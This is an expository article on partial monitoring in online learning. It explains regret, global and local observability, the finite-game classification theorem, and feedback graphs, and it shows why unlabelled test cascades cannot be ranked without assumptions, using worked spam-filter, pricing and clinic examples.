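# When partial-monitoring problems can be learned: observability, strong dominance and weak dominance

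## Acting without seeing the loss

Partial monitoring is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under incomplete feedback. A learner, which may be a person or a program, acts many times. Each action incurs a loss and gives the learner some information, but that information need not reveal the loss. The model belongs to online learning, the branch of machine learning that judges a learner by the losses it incurs while it is still learning. Rustichini began the study of partial monitoring in 1999, as Lattimore and Szepesvári recount in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018). In 2001, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer became the first to study the measure of success that is now standard.

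### One round of play

A loss function and a feedback function define the problem. The learner knows both before play starts, but not what the outcomes will be. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes each round as follows.

1. The learner picks an action from a known list.
2. At the same time, nature (the usual name for whatever produces the outcomes) draws an outcome.
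3. The learner receives a feedback signal, which depends on the action and the outcome.
4. The learner suffers a loss, which also depends on the action and the outcome. It sees neither the loss nor the outcome, except so far as the signal gives them away.

Lattimore and Szepesvári use the example of a simple spam filter. It can file a message as spam, deliver it, or ask a person for the true label and incur a known loss c.

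| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Signal if spam | Signal if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File as spam | 0 | 1 | none | none |
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| Ask a person | c | c | "spam" | "not spam" |

In the first two rows the signal is the same whatever the message was, so it doesn't show whether the filter made a mistake. The signal depends on the message only in the third row, where the filter always has a loss of c.

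How much the signal reveals varies a great deal from problem to problem. In his thesis, *The Role of Information in Online Learning* (2012), Bartók gives everyday cases. Someone who forecasts tomorrow's temperature reads the thermometer the next morning and can work out how every possible forecast would have done. That is full information. A commuter who takes the car learns how long the drive took, and has no idea how long the bus would have taken. This is bandit feedback: the learner sees the loss of the action it chose and need not see any other. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.)

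The seller of a single product is in a worse position. The buyer has a secret maximum price. If the seller asks for more than that, there is no sale and the seller bears a fixed loss. Otherwise the product sells, and the loss is the buyer's maximum minus the asking price. At an asking price of $10, the loss is $5 if the buyer would have paid $15 and zero if the buyer would have paid exactly $10, but the seller learns only that the product sold. The signal does not determine even the loss of the chosen action, so neither of the two earlier models fits.

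Whether the signal reveals the loss depends on how the loss is defined as well as on the signal, so problems are easy to misclassify. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, describes a charity worker who sells calendars door to door, also with a "sold" or "not sold" signal. The loss is the worker's wage cost minus any money received, so here the signal does reveal the loss, and an ordinary bandit algorithm is enough.

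*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that has a cheap, weak language model and an expensive, strong one, and must decide which of them answers each query. The paper assumes that the strong model is correct, and sets the loss at 1 for each query it answers and at more than 1 for each wrong answer served from the weak model. If the service uses the weak model's answer, it never learns whether that answer was right. It can find out only by paying for the strong model's answer, and then it no longer needs the weak model's.

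### Regret

A learner's total loss is a poor score, since some problems are costly for everybody. The usual remedy is to compare the learner with the best fixed action, meaning the single action that would have been cheapest had the learner played it in every round. The expected regret after n rounds is

R_n = (learner's total expected loss over n rounds) − (total expected loss of the best fixed action over n rounds).

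When the outcomes come from a fixed distribution, we can also write regret in terms of each action's gap, which is often easier to reason with. The gap is the action's expected loss per round minus that of the best action. Regret is the sum, over all actions, of the gap times the expected number of rounds in which the learner plays that action. For example, an action with a gap of 0.05 that the learner plays 10,000 times adds 500 to the regret.

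Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that R_n/n goes to zero. Researchers in the field call this learning. The learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best action, and the share of rounds in which it plays any worse action goes to zero. With linear regret, the average loss stays above that of the best action by some fixed amount. Sublinear regret doesn't guarantee a small loss, because if every action is bad, the learner still converges on the least bad one.

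Three growth rates matter most in what follows. With losses between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, they come to this:

| Regret grows like | After 1,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds | Average per round after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n | about 32 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| n^(2/3) | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| n | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

A learner with √n regret needs four times as many rounds to halve its average excess, and a learner with n^(2/3) regret needs eight times as many. With linear regret, no number of rounds is enough. Constants also matter in practice. A learner that has an excess of 0.01 in every round has a regret of 10,000 after a million rounds, the same as the n^(2/3) learner in the middle row of the table. After a billion rounds, its regret is 10 million, while the n^(2/3) learner's is 1 million. Knowing the total regret after one particular number of rounds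 is therefore not enough to determine whether it grows linearly or sublinearly.

The spam filter shows where two of these rates come from. Without the third action, the filter cannot ask for a label and receives the same signal in every round, whatever the messages are. Let m be the expected number of messages it files as spam over n rounds. Then m is the same whether every message is spam or none is. The filter's regret is n − m in the first case and m in the second, and at least one of these is n/2 or more. Every algorithm therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two cases.

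Learning becomes possible but slow if the third action, asking for the label, is restored with a loss above 1/2, which makes it worse on average than a blind guess. Lattimore and Szepesvári sketch the reason in *Bandit Algorithms*. Suppose the share of spam is either slightly above or slightly below one half, by an amount ε. The filter needs about 1/ε² labels to tell which, and each request adds a fixed amount more loss than guessing. A filter that does not request them risks guessing wrongly throughout, for a total regret of about nε over n messages. The hardest case is ε = n^(−1/3), where the regret from asking and the regret from guessing wrongly are both of order n^(2/3). With a million messages, this means ε = 0.01, about 10,000 labels, and a regret of about 10,000.

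Bartók and colleagues show that when actions and outcomes are finite in number, the worst-case regret of the best algorithm is either zero or grows like √n (up to logarithmic factors), n^(2/3) or n. Which of these applies depends on observability, a property of the loss and feedback functions that anyone can check before play begins. With infinitely many outcomes, however, every exponent from 1/2 to 1 occurs in some game, according to a result of Lattimore's cited in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025).

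### Where the outcomes come from

In the stochastic setting, nature draws each outcome independently from a fixed distribution unknown to the learner. In the adversarial setting, an opponent may choose any sequence of outcomes before play begins, and the learner has to do well against every such sequence. Some authors also study opponents who react to the learner's past actions. The learner competes with the action that has the lowest expected loss in the stochastic setting, and with the action that has the lowest total loss on the actual sequence in the adversarial setting.

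An adversary can exploit a predictable learner even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a filter files or delivers each message by a fixed rule and always sees the true label afterwards. An opponent who knows the rule can compute each decision in advance and make it wrong, so the filter errs on all n messages. One of the two constant policies, "always file" or "always deliver", errs at most n/2 times on the same sequence, so the filter's regret is at least n/2. Algorithms for the adversarial setting therefore choose their actions partly at random.

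Lattimore and Szepesvári explain in *Bandit Algorithms* that a learner can learn against an arbitrary sequence because the assumption of a stable world is now part of the definition of regret. The learner has to match only the best constant choice, which may itself do badly if the world keeps changing. The dominance results, which concern choosing among tests of unknown accuracy, belong to the stochastic setting.

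### Learnable and uniformly learnable

An instance is one possible state of the world, consisting of a fixed distribution of outcomes and the known costs. If only one instance is possible, there is nothing to learn, because an algorithm that always plays the best action for that instance has zero regret. Learning becomes a problem only when the learner faces a set of instances and does not know which one it is in. In the filter without labels, "every message is spam" and "no message is spam" are each easy alone, but no algorithm can achieve low regret on both.

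Hanawal, Szepesvári and Saligrama (2016), in *Sequential Learning without Feedback*, accordingly define success for sets, and they do so in two strengths.

- A class of instances is **learnable** if one algorithm has sublinear regret on every instance in it. The speed may depend on the instance.
- A class is **uniformly learnable** if one sublinear bound on the regret covers all its instances at once.

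The two can differ because a class may contain instances that take arbitrarily long to learn. If an algorithm's regret after n rounds on instance k is the smaller of n and k, its regret on each instance stops growing after k rounds. But after any number of rounds n, the algorithm has still learned nothing on the instances with k > n.

Ordinary bandits with yes-or-no rewards satisfy both definitions. On any fixed instance, the standard algorithm UCB1 has regret of order log n, with a constant that grows as the best two actions get closer together. With a well-chosen algorithm, the worst-case regret over all instances still grows no faster than √n. When two actions are almost equally good, it takes many rounds to tell them apart, but choosing the worse one adds little regret each time. Uniform learning becomes difficult when two instances look almost the same to the learner and a mistake in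 one of them causes a large loss.

### A clinic that never learns the diagnosis

A clinic might have three tests for the same disease, each more expensive than the last. For each patient, it runs the cheapest test first, then either acts on the result or goes on to the next test. The later tests are more accurate on average, but nobody knows by how much. Hanawal and colleagues built such a sequence from a diabetes dataset. The first test uses the patient's history, at $6. The second adds an insulin test, at $22, and the third uses every recorded measurement, at $46. In their heart-disease data the figures are $27, $300 and $601, so a clinic that always ran all three tests would spend a lot of money on accuracy it might not need.

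Each patient is one round, and the action is where the clinic stops testing. The loss is the price of the tests it ran, plus a penalty on the same scale if the last test was wrong. The best fixed action is the stopping point with the smallest sum of price and error rate.

The clinic knows the prices and sees the results of the tests it runs, but it never learns the true diagnosis. In *Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sensor Selection*, Verma, Hanawal and colleagues (2019) explain that patients may keep the outcome of a treatment private, and that in security screening, which has the same structure, a threat may be of a kind nobody has met before. The same difficulty arises with paid online workers whose skill is unknown.

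The clinic is in a harder position than the spam filter. The filter could pay to learn the true label, but the clinic can only pay for another test, and even the expensive test is sometimes wrong. After a million patients, the clinic can estimate very precisely how often the cheap and expensive tests disagree, but it still doesn't know which test was correct in those cases. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm will tell it.

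Hanawal and colleagues show that without further assumptions no algorithm can guarantee the clinic sublinear regret. Learning therefore requires a known relation between the tests and the hidden truth that rules out enough instances for the clinic to infer from the visible answers where to stop. The question for the clinic is how weak this assumption can be. This is a special case of the general question in partial monitoring of which combinations of loss, feedback and prior knowledge let a learner approach the best action without ever seeing its losses.

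## Observability: the test for finite games

Two tables define a problem with finitely many actions and outcomes. Linear algebra on those tables determines whether regret can be sublinear and, if so, how slowly it can grow.

### Cells and neighbours

The first table is the loss matrix. It has a row for each action and a column for each outcome, and we write ℓ_i for row i, the list of action i's losses. The second is the feedback matrix, which has the same shape but holds signals in place of losses. The names of the signals don't matter. What matters is which outcomes share a signal, and a signal matrix records this for each action. The signal matrix S_i has a row for each signal that action i can produce and a column for each outcome, with a 1 where the outcome produces that signal and a 0 elsewhere. In the spam filter, with "spam" as the first outcome and "not spam" as the second, the rows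 are

S_ask: (1, 0) and (0, 1)

S_file: (1, 1)

If p lists the probabilities of the outcomes, the product S_i p lists the probabilities of action i's signals. A learner that plays action i forever can estimate S_i p to any precision but learns nothing else about p.

The expected loss of action i is ℓ_i·p, the sum over outcomes of loss times probability. The cell of action i is the set of distributions p under which no other action has a smaller expected loss. With two outcomes, a single number, the share of spam, describes the distribution, and each cell is an interval. If asking a person has a loss of 0.25, delivering is best up to a spam share of 25%, asking is best from 25% to 75%, and filing is best above 75%. With three outcomes, the distributions form a triangle and the cells divide it into polygons.

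Two actions are neighbours if both have full-sized cells and the cells meet along a border one dimension smaller: a point on the interval or a line segment in the triangle. The two actions are equally good on the border, and moving p slightly off it makes one of them better. When asking has a loss of 0.25, it is a neighbour of both filing and delivering, which are not neighbours of each other. When its loss is more than 0.5, asking is never the best choice, so its cell is empty, and filing and delivering become neighbours with a border at a spam share of 50%.

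### Estimating a difference instead of a loss

The test concerns differences between losses, because a learner choosing between two actions only needs to know how their losses differ. If some outcome raised the loss of every action by the same amount, the regret would not change. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that in some games with √n regret, the learner cannot estimate the losses themselves.

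A pair of actions i and j is globally observable if we can assign a number w(k, s) to each action k and signal s so that, for every outcome x,

Σ_k w(k, signal of action k under x) = (loss of i under x) − (loss of j under x).

Equivalently, ℓ_i − ℓ_j is a linear combination of the rows of all the signal matrices. A game is globally observable if all its pairs of neighbouring actions are.

The sum runs over every action, but the learner plays only one action per round, so it estimates the sum by choosing actions at random. If it plays action k with probability P_k, sees the signal s and records w(k, s)/P_k, the average of the recorded values is the full sum. In the spam filter, w(k, s) is −1 for the answer "spam", +1 for the answer "not spam" and 0 for everything else. A filter that asks about one message in ten at random records −10 or +10 in those rounds and 0 in the others, and its long-run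 average is the loss of filing minus the loss of delivering.

It is enough to check neighbouring actions, because loss differences add up along a chain of neighbours. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) uses such chains to compare any two actions with full-sized cells. Bartók and colleagues write the condition for every pair of actions, which is too strict if taken literally. Suppose there are three outcomes, and every action's signal shows only whether the first one occurred. Two actions have losses (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0), so the signal reveals both losses and the learner can achieve √n regret. Now add a third action with losses (2, 2, 3). It is always worse than the other two, so the learner never needs to play it and adding it doesn't make the game harder. But the signals cannot separate the second outcome from the third, so the learner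 cannot determine how much worse the third action is. The literal condition therefore fails, and the game would count as unlearnable.

### Two worlds with the same signals

Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved in 2001 that if a pair of neighbours is not globally observable, every algorithm has linear regret in some world. The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same signals but have different best actions.

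1. **Find a hidden direction.** Since ℓ_i − ℓ_j is not a combination of the rows of the signal matrices, there is a vector v that is perpendicular to all of those rows but not to ℓ_i − ℓ_j. This means that S_k v = 0 for every action k. We can scale v so that (ℓ_i − ℓ_j)·v = 1.
2. **Check that v leads from one distribution to another.** Each outcome produces exactly one signal for a given action, so the rows of a signal matrix add up to a row of ones. As v is perpendicular to that row as well, its entries sum to zero, and adding a multiple of v to a distribution leaves the total probability at 1.
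3. **Step off the border in both directions.** Choose a distribution p_0 on the border between the two cells that gives every outcome a positive probability. Neighbours always have one. For a small enough ε, both p_0 − εv and p_0 + εv are valid distributions. Call them world A and world B. Actions i and j are equally good at p_0, so i is better than j by ε in world A, and j is better than i by ε in world B.
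4. **Compare the signals.** For every action k, the products S_k(p_0 − εv) and S_k(p_0 + εv) both equal S_k p_0. Every signal is therefore equally likely in the two worlds, and any algorithm plays each action equally often, on average, in both.
5. **Add the regrets.** Take any action k. Its expected loss minus that of i in world A, plus its expected loss minus that of j in world B, comes to 2(ℓ_k − ℓ_i)·p_0 + ε. The first term cannot be negative, because i is optimal at p_0. Each round therefore adds at least ε to the sum of the two regrets, and after n rounds at least one of them is εn/2 or more.

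Because ε depends on the game but not on n, the regret is linear in n. An adversary can cause as much regret as random outcomes do, since some fixed sequence of outcomes must be at least as bad for the learner as the average random one.

Feedback that identifies most outcomes can still be too little to learn which action is better. Bartók and colleagues give an example with two actions and six outcomes. The first action's loss is the number of the outcome, from 1 to 6, and the second action's loss is 7 minus that number. Both actions reveal outcomes 1 to 4 exactly, but outcomes 5 and 6 produce the same signal. Suppose that outcome 1 occurs 45% of the time. If outcome 5 occurs the other 55%, the first action loses 3.2 on average and the second loses 3.8. If outcome 6 occurs instead, the first loses 3.75 and the second 3.25. The learner sees the same signals in both cases, so whichever action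 it prefers, in one of them it loses on average at least 0.5 more than necessary each time it plays that action.

This argument also rules out learnability in the weaker sense, where the speed may depend on the instance. If an algorithm had sublinear regret in both world A and world B, at whatever speeds, the sum of the two regrets would be sublinear, but that sum is at least εn. When the game is globally observable, a single sublinear bound holds for all outcome distributions. A finite game where every distribution is possible is therefore learnable exactly when it is uniformly learnable. The two can differ only if the set of distributions is restricted or the game is infinite.

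### The price of information

Global observability lets the learner get its information from any action, even one with a very large loss. In the earlier example, the seller never learns the buyer's maximum price. Suppose the possible prices are $1, $2 and $3, a lost sale costs 2, and 47% of buyers would pay at most $1, 4% at most $2 and 49% at most $3.

| Price | Loss if maximum is $1 | Loss if maximum is $2 | Loss if maximum is $3 | Expected loss |
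|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.02 |
| $2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.43 |
| $3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.02 |

The lowest and highest prices are equally good here, and they are neighbours. If 1% of buyers raise their maximum from $1 to $2, the expected loss at $1 rises to 1.03 and $3 becomes the better price. If 1% instead lower their maximum from $2 to $1, the loss at $1 falls to 1.01 and $1 becomes better. In both cases everyone buys at $1 and 49% buy at $3, so the seller can detect the change only by trying $2, where 54% buy in the first case and 52% in the second. Each attempt at $2 has an expected loss about 0.4 higher than the better of the other two prices.

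A pair of neighbours is locally observable if the numbers w can be zero for every action other than the two neighbours (with an exception for some degenerate cases, discussed below). Any two consecutive prices pass this test. To get the loss at the higher price minus the loss at the lower one, the seller counts +2 for a lost sale at the higher price, −1 for a sale there, and −2 for a lost sale at the lower price. The prices $1 and $3 fail. The difference between their losses is the sum of the differences for the two consecutive pairs, so the pair is still globally observable, but only with feedback from the $2 price.

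Whether information is available locally determines the rate. If the two best actions differ by ε, it takes about 1/ε² observations to find out which is better.

If every observation adds a fixed amount to the loss, the learner faces the same trade-off as the filter that paid for labels, and its regret is of order n^(2/3). If the learner can get the observations by playing the two neighbours, its loss in each round is at most ε more than that of the best choice. The total regret is about 1/ε if the learner has time to find out which neighbour is better, and at most nε if it doesn't. The smaller of these two amounts is largest when ε = 1/√n, where both equal √n.

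Following this reasoning, the classification theorem lists every possible case. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best algorithm's worst-case regret is as follows, whether outcomes are random or chosen in advance by an adversary.

| Property of the game | Regret grows like |
|---|---|
| One action is optimal under every distribution | 0 |
| No such action, but every pair of neighbours is locally observable | √n |
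| Every pair of neighbours is globally observable, but some pair is not locally observable | n^(2/3) |
| Some pair of neighbours is not globally observable | n |

Full-information games and bandit games are always locally observable. In a bandit game the signal is the loss, so the learner can compare two actions by subtracting one's average loss from the other's. For a game with N actions, Bartók and colleagues find the cells and neighbours by solving N + N² linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. Each observability condition is then a system of linear equations.

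Their algorithm for random outcomes also shows why the use of a third action for information must be limited. It estimates the loss difference between every pair of neighbours, with a confidence interval. When an interval excludes zero, the algorithm discards the distributions on the wrong side of that border, and any action that can no longer be optimal. Among the actions that remain useful, it plays the one that should reduce the uncertainty most. This works when the game is locally observable. In the pricing game, however, $1 and $3 may have exactly the same expected loss, in which case the interval never excludes zero. The algorithm would keep playing $2 forever to measure a difference that doesn't exist, and its regret would be linear. Bartók and colleagues therefore cap the number of rounds in which the algorithm may play an action purely for information. By round t the cap is of order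 t^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

### Guessing labels

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) analyses three small games about guessing one of two labels. In all three, a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a right guess has a loss of 0, but each game has a different rate.

| Game | What reveals the label | Regret grows like |
|---|---|---|
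| Two guesses only | Nothing | n |
| Two guesses and a request for the label | The request, which always costs 1 | n^(2/3) |
| Two guesses, one of which is informative | Filing the message as spam | √n |

The first game is the filter without labels. Its hidden direction is the spam share itself, so the two-world proof applies.

In the second game the learner can measure the spam share, which makes the game globally observable. But filing and delivering are neighbours at a share of 50%, and neither produces a useful signal. At that share, a guess has an average loss of 0.5 and a request has a loss of 1, so each label adds 0.5 to the learner's loss compared with guessing.

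In the third game, a clerk reads everything in the spam folder and reports any mistakes. Filing a message now reveals its label, while delivering it still reveals nothing. One informative action is enough. Subtracting the loss of delivering from the losses of both actions, outcome by outcome, leaves the regret unchanged. Delivering then always has a loss of 0, while filing has a loss of −1 for spam and +1 for a legitimate message, and its signal shows which. The learner now has a bandit problem with one known action and one unknown action, and it can learn about the unknown one by playing it. Researchers call this game apple tasting, after a grower who can check an apple only by biting into it, which spoils a good one for sale. The choice between a weak and a strong language model has the same structure and the same rate.

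With two outcomes, an action's signal either identifies the outcome or gives away nothing, and Antos and colleagues derive a simple rule from this. List the actions that have full-sized cells in order of the spam share at which they are best. If no two consecutive actions on the list are both uninformative, the rate is √n. If two are, but some action in the game is informative, the rate is n^(2/3). If no action is informative and the list has at least two entries, it is n. (The rule leaves out some degenerate games.)

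The price of a request can therefore change the rate of the regret as well as its size. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, the regret of the filter that can ask a person falls from n^(2/3) to √n when the price is above zero and at most 0.5. At a price of 0.25, the rate is lower because asking has its own cell, between those of filing and delivering. Whenever the filter is near a border, one of the two best actions is therefore to ask.

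If asking has a loss of exactly 0.5, the exception in the definition of local observability applies. Asking is then optimal only at a spam share of 50%. An action like this, whose cell is not empty but is less than full-sized, is called degenerate. Filing and delivering are still neighbours and their signals are still useless, so a definition based only on the two neighbours' signals would imply n^(2/3) regret. But asking adds no expected loss on the border between their cells, because its losses (0.5, 0.5) are the average of (0, 1) and (1, 0). The general definition therefore also allows the numbers w to be nonzero for any action whose losses are a weighted average of the two neighbours' losses. This includes duplicates, which have the same losses as one of the neighbours but may have better signals.

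Just above 0.5, the jump in the rate matters only when n is large. Suppose that each request incurs a loss of 0.5 + δ. Near the border, the filter's regret is about δ/ε² if it requests the labels it needs, or about nε if it guesses wrongly throughout. These are equal when ε = (δ/n)^(1/3), which gives a regret of about δ^(1/3) n^(2/3). This exceeds √n only once n is larger than about 1/δ². With a loss of 0.51 per request, the filter would have to process something like 10,000 messages, ignoring constants, before its regret was noticeably higher than with a loss of 0.50.

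### How the classification came together

The theorem took almost two decades to prove. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed in 2001 that a finite game either has linear regret or allows regret of about n^(3/4). In 2006 Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz improved the n^(3/4) bound to n^(2/3) with the same algorithm. They also proved that no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the game where requesting a label incurs a loss of 1, and asked which games allow a faster rate. Antos and colleagues answered the question for nearly all games with two outcomes. Bartók, Pál and Szepesvári then covered games with any finite number of outcomes when the outcomes are random, and Foster and Rakhlin covered adversarial outcomes in games without degenerate actions.

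Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification in 2018 by settling the remaining case, degenerate games with an adversary. The earlier algorithm played degenerate actions only in a small fixed share of rounds, which can be too rarely for √n regret. The new algorithm adjusts that share according to how often it plays the neighbouring actions. Lattimore and Szepesvári also found that the earlier proofs for adversarial outcomes had wrongly swapped an average and a maximum, and they avoided this error.

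The rates leave out constants, and for a long time these could be arbitrarily large even in small games. *Exploration by Optimisation* removed that problem for locally observable games without degenerate or duplicate actions. With k actions and at most m different signals per action, its algorithm has expected regret of at most 2mk^(3/2)√(3n log k). For the filter that can ask for 0.25, this bound is about 38√n, which is smaller than n, and therefore informative, only after about 1,400 messages.

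### Linear and contextual games

Finite tables cannot describe a loss that takes a continuum of values, so linear partial monitoring uses vectors instead. The hidden outcome is a vector z, each action a has a known vector ψ_a, and the loss is the product ψ_a·z. The signal is a list of products of z with the action's observation vectors, which are also known but may be quite different from ψ_a. Global observability means that for any two actions a and b, ψ_a − ψ_b is a linear combination of the observation vectors of all actions. Local observability means that for any convex set of possible outcomes, the actions that are optimal for some outcome in the set can be compared with one another using only their own observations.

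Kirschner and co-authors proved that the classification also holds in this model when the learner receives noisy observations of a fixed outcome. In 2025, Di Gennaro and colleagues obtained the matching √n and n^(2/3) bounds for the case where an adversary chooses the outcomes. In one of their examples, the learner picks two items and incurs both losses but observes only the difference between them. The game is locally observable even though the learner never finds out how large any loss is.

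Another of their examples shows how much the rate can leave out. Each action's signal is mostly the average of all losses, with a weight of only ε on the action's own loss. Subtracting two signals cancels the average, and dividing by ε then gives the exact loss difference, so the game is locally observable for every positive ε. But when ε is 0.01, the learner has to multiply the difference between signals by 100, and the guarantee gets worse accordingly.

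In contextual games the learner receives some information before each decision, such as the text of a message, and the outcome probabilities depend on it. Regret compares the learner with the best action for each context. The lower bounds also hold here, because an ordinary game is a contextual game in which the context is always the same. Matching upper bounds were already known, but the algorithm that achieved them had to solve a minimax problem with no known efficient solution in every round. Balagopalan and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithms that reach both rates with general prediction models. They reduce the task to regression, predicting the outcome probabilities from past contexts, actions and signals. The guarantee assumes that the learner's class of models contains the true relation between context and outcome.

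The classification is also finding uses in conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of candidate answers and aims to include the true one with a chosen frequency. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) turns the version in which the learner gets no feedback on its sets into a partial-monitoring game, so any algorithm for general partial monitoring applies.

### Feedback graphs

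For one large family of problems, we can find the rate by looking at a graph. In this feedback graph, each action is a vertex, and an arrow from action i to action j means that playing i reveals the loss of j. A loop means that playing an action reveals that action's own loss. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) defines three properties of a vertex.

- A vertex is **observable** if at least one arrow points to it, including a loop.
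- It is **strongly observable** if it has a loop, or if arrows from all the other vertices point to it.
- It is **weakly observable** if it is observable but not strongly observable.

The regret is of order √n if all vertices are strongly observable, of order n^(2/3) if all are observable but some only weakly, and linear if any vertex is unobservable. According to Di Gennaro and colleagues, strongly observable graphs correspond to local observability, and graphs that are only weakly observable correspond to global observability.

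Alon and colleagues describe a police officer who guards one of several places each day. In the evening the officer gets a report of all crimes, but can't tell whether being at the chosen place prevented one there. The graph has every arrow except the loops. It is strongly observable, and the regret has the same order as with full information, because guarding either of two places reveals the loss of the other. In a graph with ten actions and all 100 arrows, every action reveals every loss. Deleting just two arrows, the loop at action 1 and the arrow from action 2 to action 1, raises the order of the regret from √n to n^(2/3). Neither action 1 nor action 2 then reveals the loss of action 1, so when these are the two best actions, the learner has to play a worse one to learn that loss.

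The size of the n^(2/3) regret depends on which actions reveal which losses. Alon and colleagues call a set of vertices weakly dominating if their arrows together reach every weakly observable vertex. If the smallest such set has δ members, the regret is of order δ^(1/3) n^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In the game with a costly label request, the request alone forms such a set. Weak dominance, which Hanawal and colleagues introduced, is an unrelated condition on tests that compares the extra cost of a later test with how often it disagrees with the optimal one. In partial monitoring, "dominated" has another meaning and describes an action with an empty cell.

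### When some worlds are impossible

The classification counts every outcome distribution as possible. The problem may be easier if some of them can be ruled out. Bartók and colleagues prove that if the true distribution stays a fixed distance away from every border where local observability fails, a learner can achieve regret of order √n, up to logarithmic factors, even in a game whose general rate is n^(2/3). Their algorithm doesn't need to know about the restriction. In the pricing game, the condition holds if the distribution of buyers' maximum prices has a single peak and falls off steeply on both sides. Then only the price at the peak and the one just below it can be optimal, and the seller can compare those two directly. The example with 47% of buyers at $1 and 49% at $3 has two peaks, which is why the extreme prices competed.

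Prior knowledge can also make a game with linear regret learnable. In the game with six outcomes, a learner that knows outcome 6 never occurs can identify every outcome from its signal, so the game becomes locally observable. The two-world proof no longer applies because it requires both worlds to be possible.

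## Why unlabelled tests cannot be ranked without assumptions

The clinic that never learns the diagnosis has a partial-monitoring problem with finitely many actions and outcomes, so the observability test applies, and the problem fails it. Hanawal, Szepesvari and Saligrama (2017) name this problem unsupervised sensor selection in *Unsupervised Sequential Sensor Acquisition*. They call the failure unsurprising, since the learner doesn't get any labels, even unreliable ones.

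### The cascade

The cascade consists of K tests in a fixed order. Test i gives a yes-or-no output, Y^i. The true diagnosis Y, the label, is also yes or no. A single joint probability distribution over these K + 1 values describes the patients. For each new patient, the learner picks the test i at which to stop, sees only Y^1 to Y^i, and has a loss of C_i, plus 1 if Y^i differs from Y.

Here C_i is the known cumulative cost of tests 1 to i. The error rate γ_i is the unknown probability that Y^i differs from Y, so stopping at test i has an expected loss of C_i + γ_i. If several tests tie for the smallest expected loss, Verma and colleagues count the last of them as optimal because it has the lowest error rate among them.

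Costs and mistakes are measured on the same scale, where one mistake counts as 1. If the clinic would pay $100 to avoid a wrong result, a $20 test has a cost of 0.2.

*Sequential Decision Problems with Weak Feedback* (Verma, 2021) allows the output of test i to be any function of the first i results, such as a majority vote. Combining the tests in a cleverer way therefore gives the clinic another output that is just as hard to assess.

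Hanawal and colleagues also assume the learner knows that each test in the cascade has a lower error rate than the one before it, but not how much lower.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

We can split the distribution of patients into two parts. The first, the feedback distribution, gives the probability of each pattern of test outputs, such as "test 1 positive, test 2 negative". The second gives the probability that the label is positive for each pattern.

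The clinic can learn the feedback distribution as precisely as it likes by running all K tests on enough patients. If it stops at test i, it learns only about patterns of the first i outputs. No signal depends on the label, so the clinic cannot learn anything about the second part.

The hidden part is also larger than the part the clinic can learn, however many tests it buys. K tests have 2^K possible patterns. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the feedback distribution has 2^K − 1 free numbers, while the hidden part has one number for each pattern, or 2^K. With two tests, the clinic can learn three numbers and four stay hidden. With ten tests, it can learn 1,023, and 1,024 stay hidden.

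Suppose that two tests have error rates of 0.3 and 0.1. In another possible population, every patient has the same outputs but the opposite diagnosis, so the error rates are 0.7 and 0.9 and the first test is more accurate. The clinic sees the same results in both populations, so it can't tell which test is more accurate without assumptions. Assuming that error rates fall along the cascade rules out the second population.

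Knowing the order of accuracy is still not enough, since the clinic has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth its price. Take two tests that disagree with probability p. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so only the disagreements contribute to the difference between their error rates. The label has just two values, which means that exactly one test is right in each disagreement. Let q be the share of disagreements in which test 2 is the one that is right. Then test 1 errs alone with probability pq, test 2 errs alone with probability p(1 − q), and

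γ_1 − γ_2 = pq − p(1 − q) = p(2q − 1).

Test 2 is worth its extra cost if p(2q − 1) is larger than C_2 − C_1. The clinic can estimate p by counting disagreements, but it cannot estimate q. If it knows that test 2 is at least as accurate as test 1, it can conclude only that q is at least 1/2.

A Bayesian clinic is in the same position. It starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities and updates it as results arrive. If its initial beliefs about q are independent of its beliefs about the feedback distribution, its beliefs about q will not change, even after a million patients.

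### Worlds A and B

Suppose the two tests disagree on 30% of patients and test 2 costs 0.2 more. By the formula, test 2 is the better choice if it is right in more than five sixths of the disagreements.

In world A, test 2 is always right. In world B, the label is the shared output when the tests agree, and it follows test 2 in two thirds of the disagreements. Here is one way the results of 1,000 patients could look:

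| Test 1 | Test 2 | Patients | Ill in world A | Ill in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| negative | negative | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| positive | negative | 150 | 0 | 50 |
| negative | positive | 150 | 150 | 100 |

The clinic sees at most the first three columns. In world A, test 1 is wrong for all 300 patients on whom the tests disagree. In world B, test 1 is wrong for 200 of them and test 2 for the other 100. The expected losses, excluding C_1, which the clinic incurs whatever it does, are as follows.

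| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of test 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Error rate of test 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss if the clinic stops at test 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss if the clinic stops at test 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Test 2 is better by 0.1 in world A, and test 1 is better by 0.1 in world B.

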